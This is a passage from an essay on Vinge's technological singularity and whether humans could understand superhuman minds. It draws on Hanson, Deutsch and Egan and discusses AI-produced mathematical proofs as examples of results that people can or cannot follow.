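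The novelists were more relaxed. Gregory Benford, also a physicist, expected most people to take no part in the singularity and barely notice it, while a minority moved on out of their sight. Vinge doubted only Benford's view that the minority would still depend on everyone else for physical power. The Australian writer Damien Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", said Vinge meant only a barrier to confident prediction. He quoted another contributor, Anders Sandberg, who warned that people were using "unpredictable" to end discussions, much as believers use the will of God.

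Hanson repeated the warning and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who did this. He saw no wall across the future, only the usual fog, and said Vinge obviously didn't believe in the wall either, since he enjoyed thinking about what lay behind it. In his 1993 paper, for example, Vinge had predicted that greater minds would still want human-level automation for lesser jobs such as signal processing, and that some of these automated workers might be the closest things left to people.

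Vinge conceded a good deal. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim. He was prepared to defend a milder version, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He also described a superhuman mind that people might partly understand. He reasoned that most human thinking is unconscious, so a greater mind might have a conscious part no deeper than ours, guided in its decisions by an enormously better intuition. Hanson wrote that this had mostly satisfied him. In the public discussion, Hal Finney (1998) suggested that even if we are like ants to such minds, ants do predict some aspects of human behaviour.

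The milder claim, that things would be less understandable, is easier to believe but much harder to test, because Vinge didn't say how much less. It is still a problem for novelists. A forecaster who knows that nobody will copy a quantum state, or that the colonised region will be roughly a sphere, has achieved something real, but that knowledge wouldn't help a novelist describe a single room or write a single conversation.

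Vinge also thought speculating about superhuman minds was worthwhile, regardless of his intuition. If the change came slowly, he wrote, it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so".

### Is there a ceiling on human understanding?

Hanson also criticized the goldfish comparison. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand us because it can't think abstractly at all, not because we are a certain distance above it on a scale of intelligence. People have language and can reason about things they have never seen. He thought any creature that can do that should be able to grasp the general nature of minds much more capable than its own.

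The physicist David Deutsch takes this further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any being can understand. A computer with a small set of basic operations and enough memory can run any program that any other computer can run, and Deutsch thinks the ability to create explanations is universal in the same way. A greater mind might be faster or remember more, but people can use machines to make up the difference. He argues that saying we still couldn't understand some part of the world is like appealing to the supernatural.

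The novelist Greg Egan holds a similar view. He told the Australian magazine *Aurealis* in 2009 that his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation his new iMac could, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspected that much the same was true of minds. Aliens a billion years ahead of us would have a lot to tell us, he thought, but we could understand it with enough patience and a very large notebook. In Vinge's terms, Egan accepts weak superhumanity but doubts that the strong kind exists.

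One reply is that lifespan limits how patient a person can be. Someone who lives to eighty could not finish a theory that takes ten thousand years to read, even if they could understand it given unlimited time. Sullivan, who defended a view like Egan's in the symposium, conceded that we might not have the memory to hold all the parts of some ideas at once. Deutsch would answer that we can enlarge our memory. But a person who does that has amplified their intelligence, and Vinge already agreed that such people would understand their world. On this point, Deutsch and Vinge disagree more about whether to count such people as "us" than about what is possible.

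A deeper objection is that someone can follow every step of something without understanding it. The person who spends 68,000 years running Deep Blue on paper will get every move right but may not know why any of them was good. Deutsch would agree, since his claim is about explanations, not calculation. But the mathematics of universal computers covers only calculation, so it doesn't prove his claim and is only an analogy, like the goldfish. The main disagreement is about whether everything important in a world of greater minds has an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. Neither side can show this in advance, and Sullivan admitted that if he was wrong he might never know it.

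The goldfish analogy looks weaker than Deutsch and Egan's view. Vinge needs a threshold above us like the one Hanson sees between us and fish, and his only evidence for it is that earlier threshold. Deutsch and Egan can at least point to centuries in which people learned to explain things their ancestors could not have imagined, such as quantum mechanics.

Even if Deutsch is right, forecasters still can't foresee much of the future. He also argues, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could say today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. This argument resembles Yudkowsky's about copying Deep Blue's moves, but it applies to ordinary human scientists. In Deutsch's view, the future has always been largely unforeseeable, but people will always be able to understand it afterwards.

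### Unforeseen and unintelligible

Vinge's concession about amplified humans means that whether a world is unintelligible depends on who is trying to understand it. The person who became able to understand it might also have changed a great deal. Vinge told Lightspeed that he was sure he understood the zygote he grew from as well as it had ever understood itself, but that it didn't understand him very well. Few people would be reassured to hear that their future will make sense to a being as different from them as they are from a zygote.

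For people who stay as they are, whether they can understand a greater mind's work matters a good deal, even if they didn't foresee it. A mathematical result from December 2026 shows that unforeseen work can still be intelligible. A Hilbert space is a version of ordinary space, with lengths and angles, that can have infinitely many dimensions. An operator on it is a rule that moves the points in a regular way and never stretches anything by more than a fixed factor. When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays where it is, and mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace. For decades they tried to find out whether every operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the single point at the centre and the whole space. Per Enflo, who had found an operator without one in a broader class of spaces, posted a paper in 2023 arguing that in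 Hilbert spaces the answer was yes.

An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace. The proof fills five pages, which Antipov (2026) emphasises in his headline, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The auditors rebuilt a formal version from scratch, and it passed three independent proof checkers. People had failed for decades to produce such a proof but could follow this one, so they were in Twain's position rather than the goldfish's.

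Other machine proofs are harder to understand. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, runs to 17.4 million lines of formal code. Six checkers accept it, but nobody has read it or can explain why it works, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). A person reading one line a second, day and night, would finish in about 200 days, and probably wouldn't understand it any better than the man with the pencil understands chess. The proof may contain a short explanation that people or machines could extract. If it doesn't, the result would be a small example of what Vinge feared, a fact that people can rely on but can't understand.

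Neither proof shows what a strongly superhuman mind would produce, since excelling at mathematics isn't the same as surpassing people in every kind of thinking. But novelists could use the short one to get around step 1. Campbell assumed that an author's helpers would be human, whereas a machine wrote this proof. A novelist could now present those five pages as a character's own work. The character would be no cleverer than the machine, but readers who know the subject could check that her reasoning is better than anything the author could have done.

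A world, unlike a proof, also changes while people study it. Suppose greater minds published a five-page paper every minute, each as clear as this one, and a good mathematician needed a day to absorb each. She could understand any paper she chose, but for every one she finished, 1,439 others would appear.
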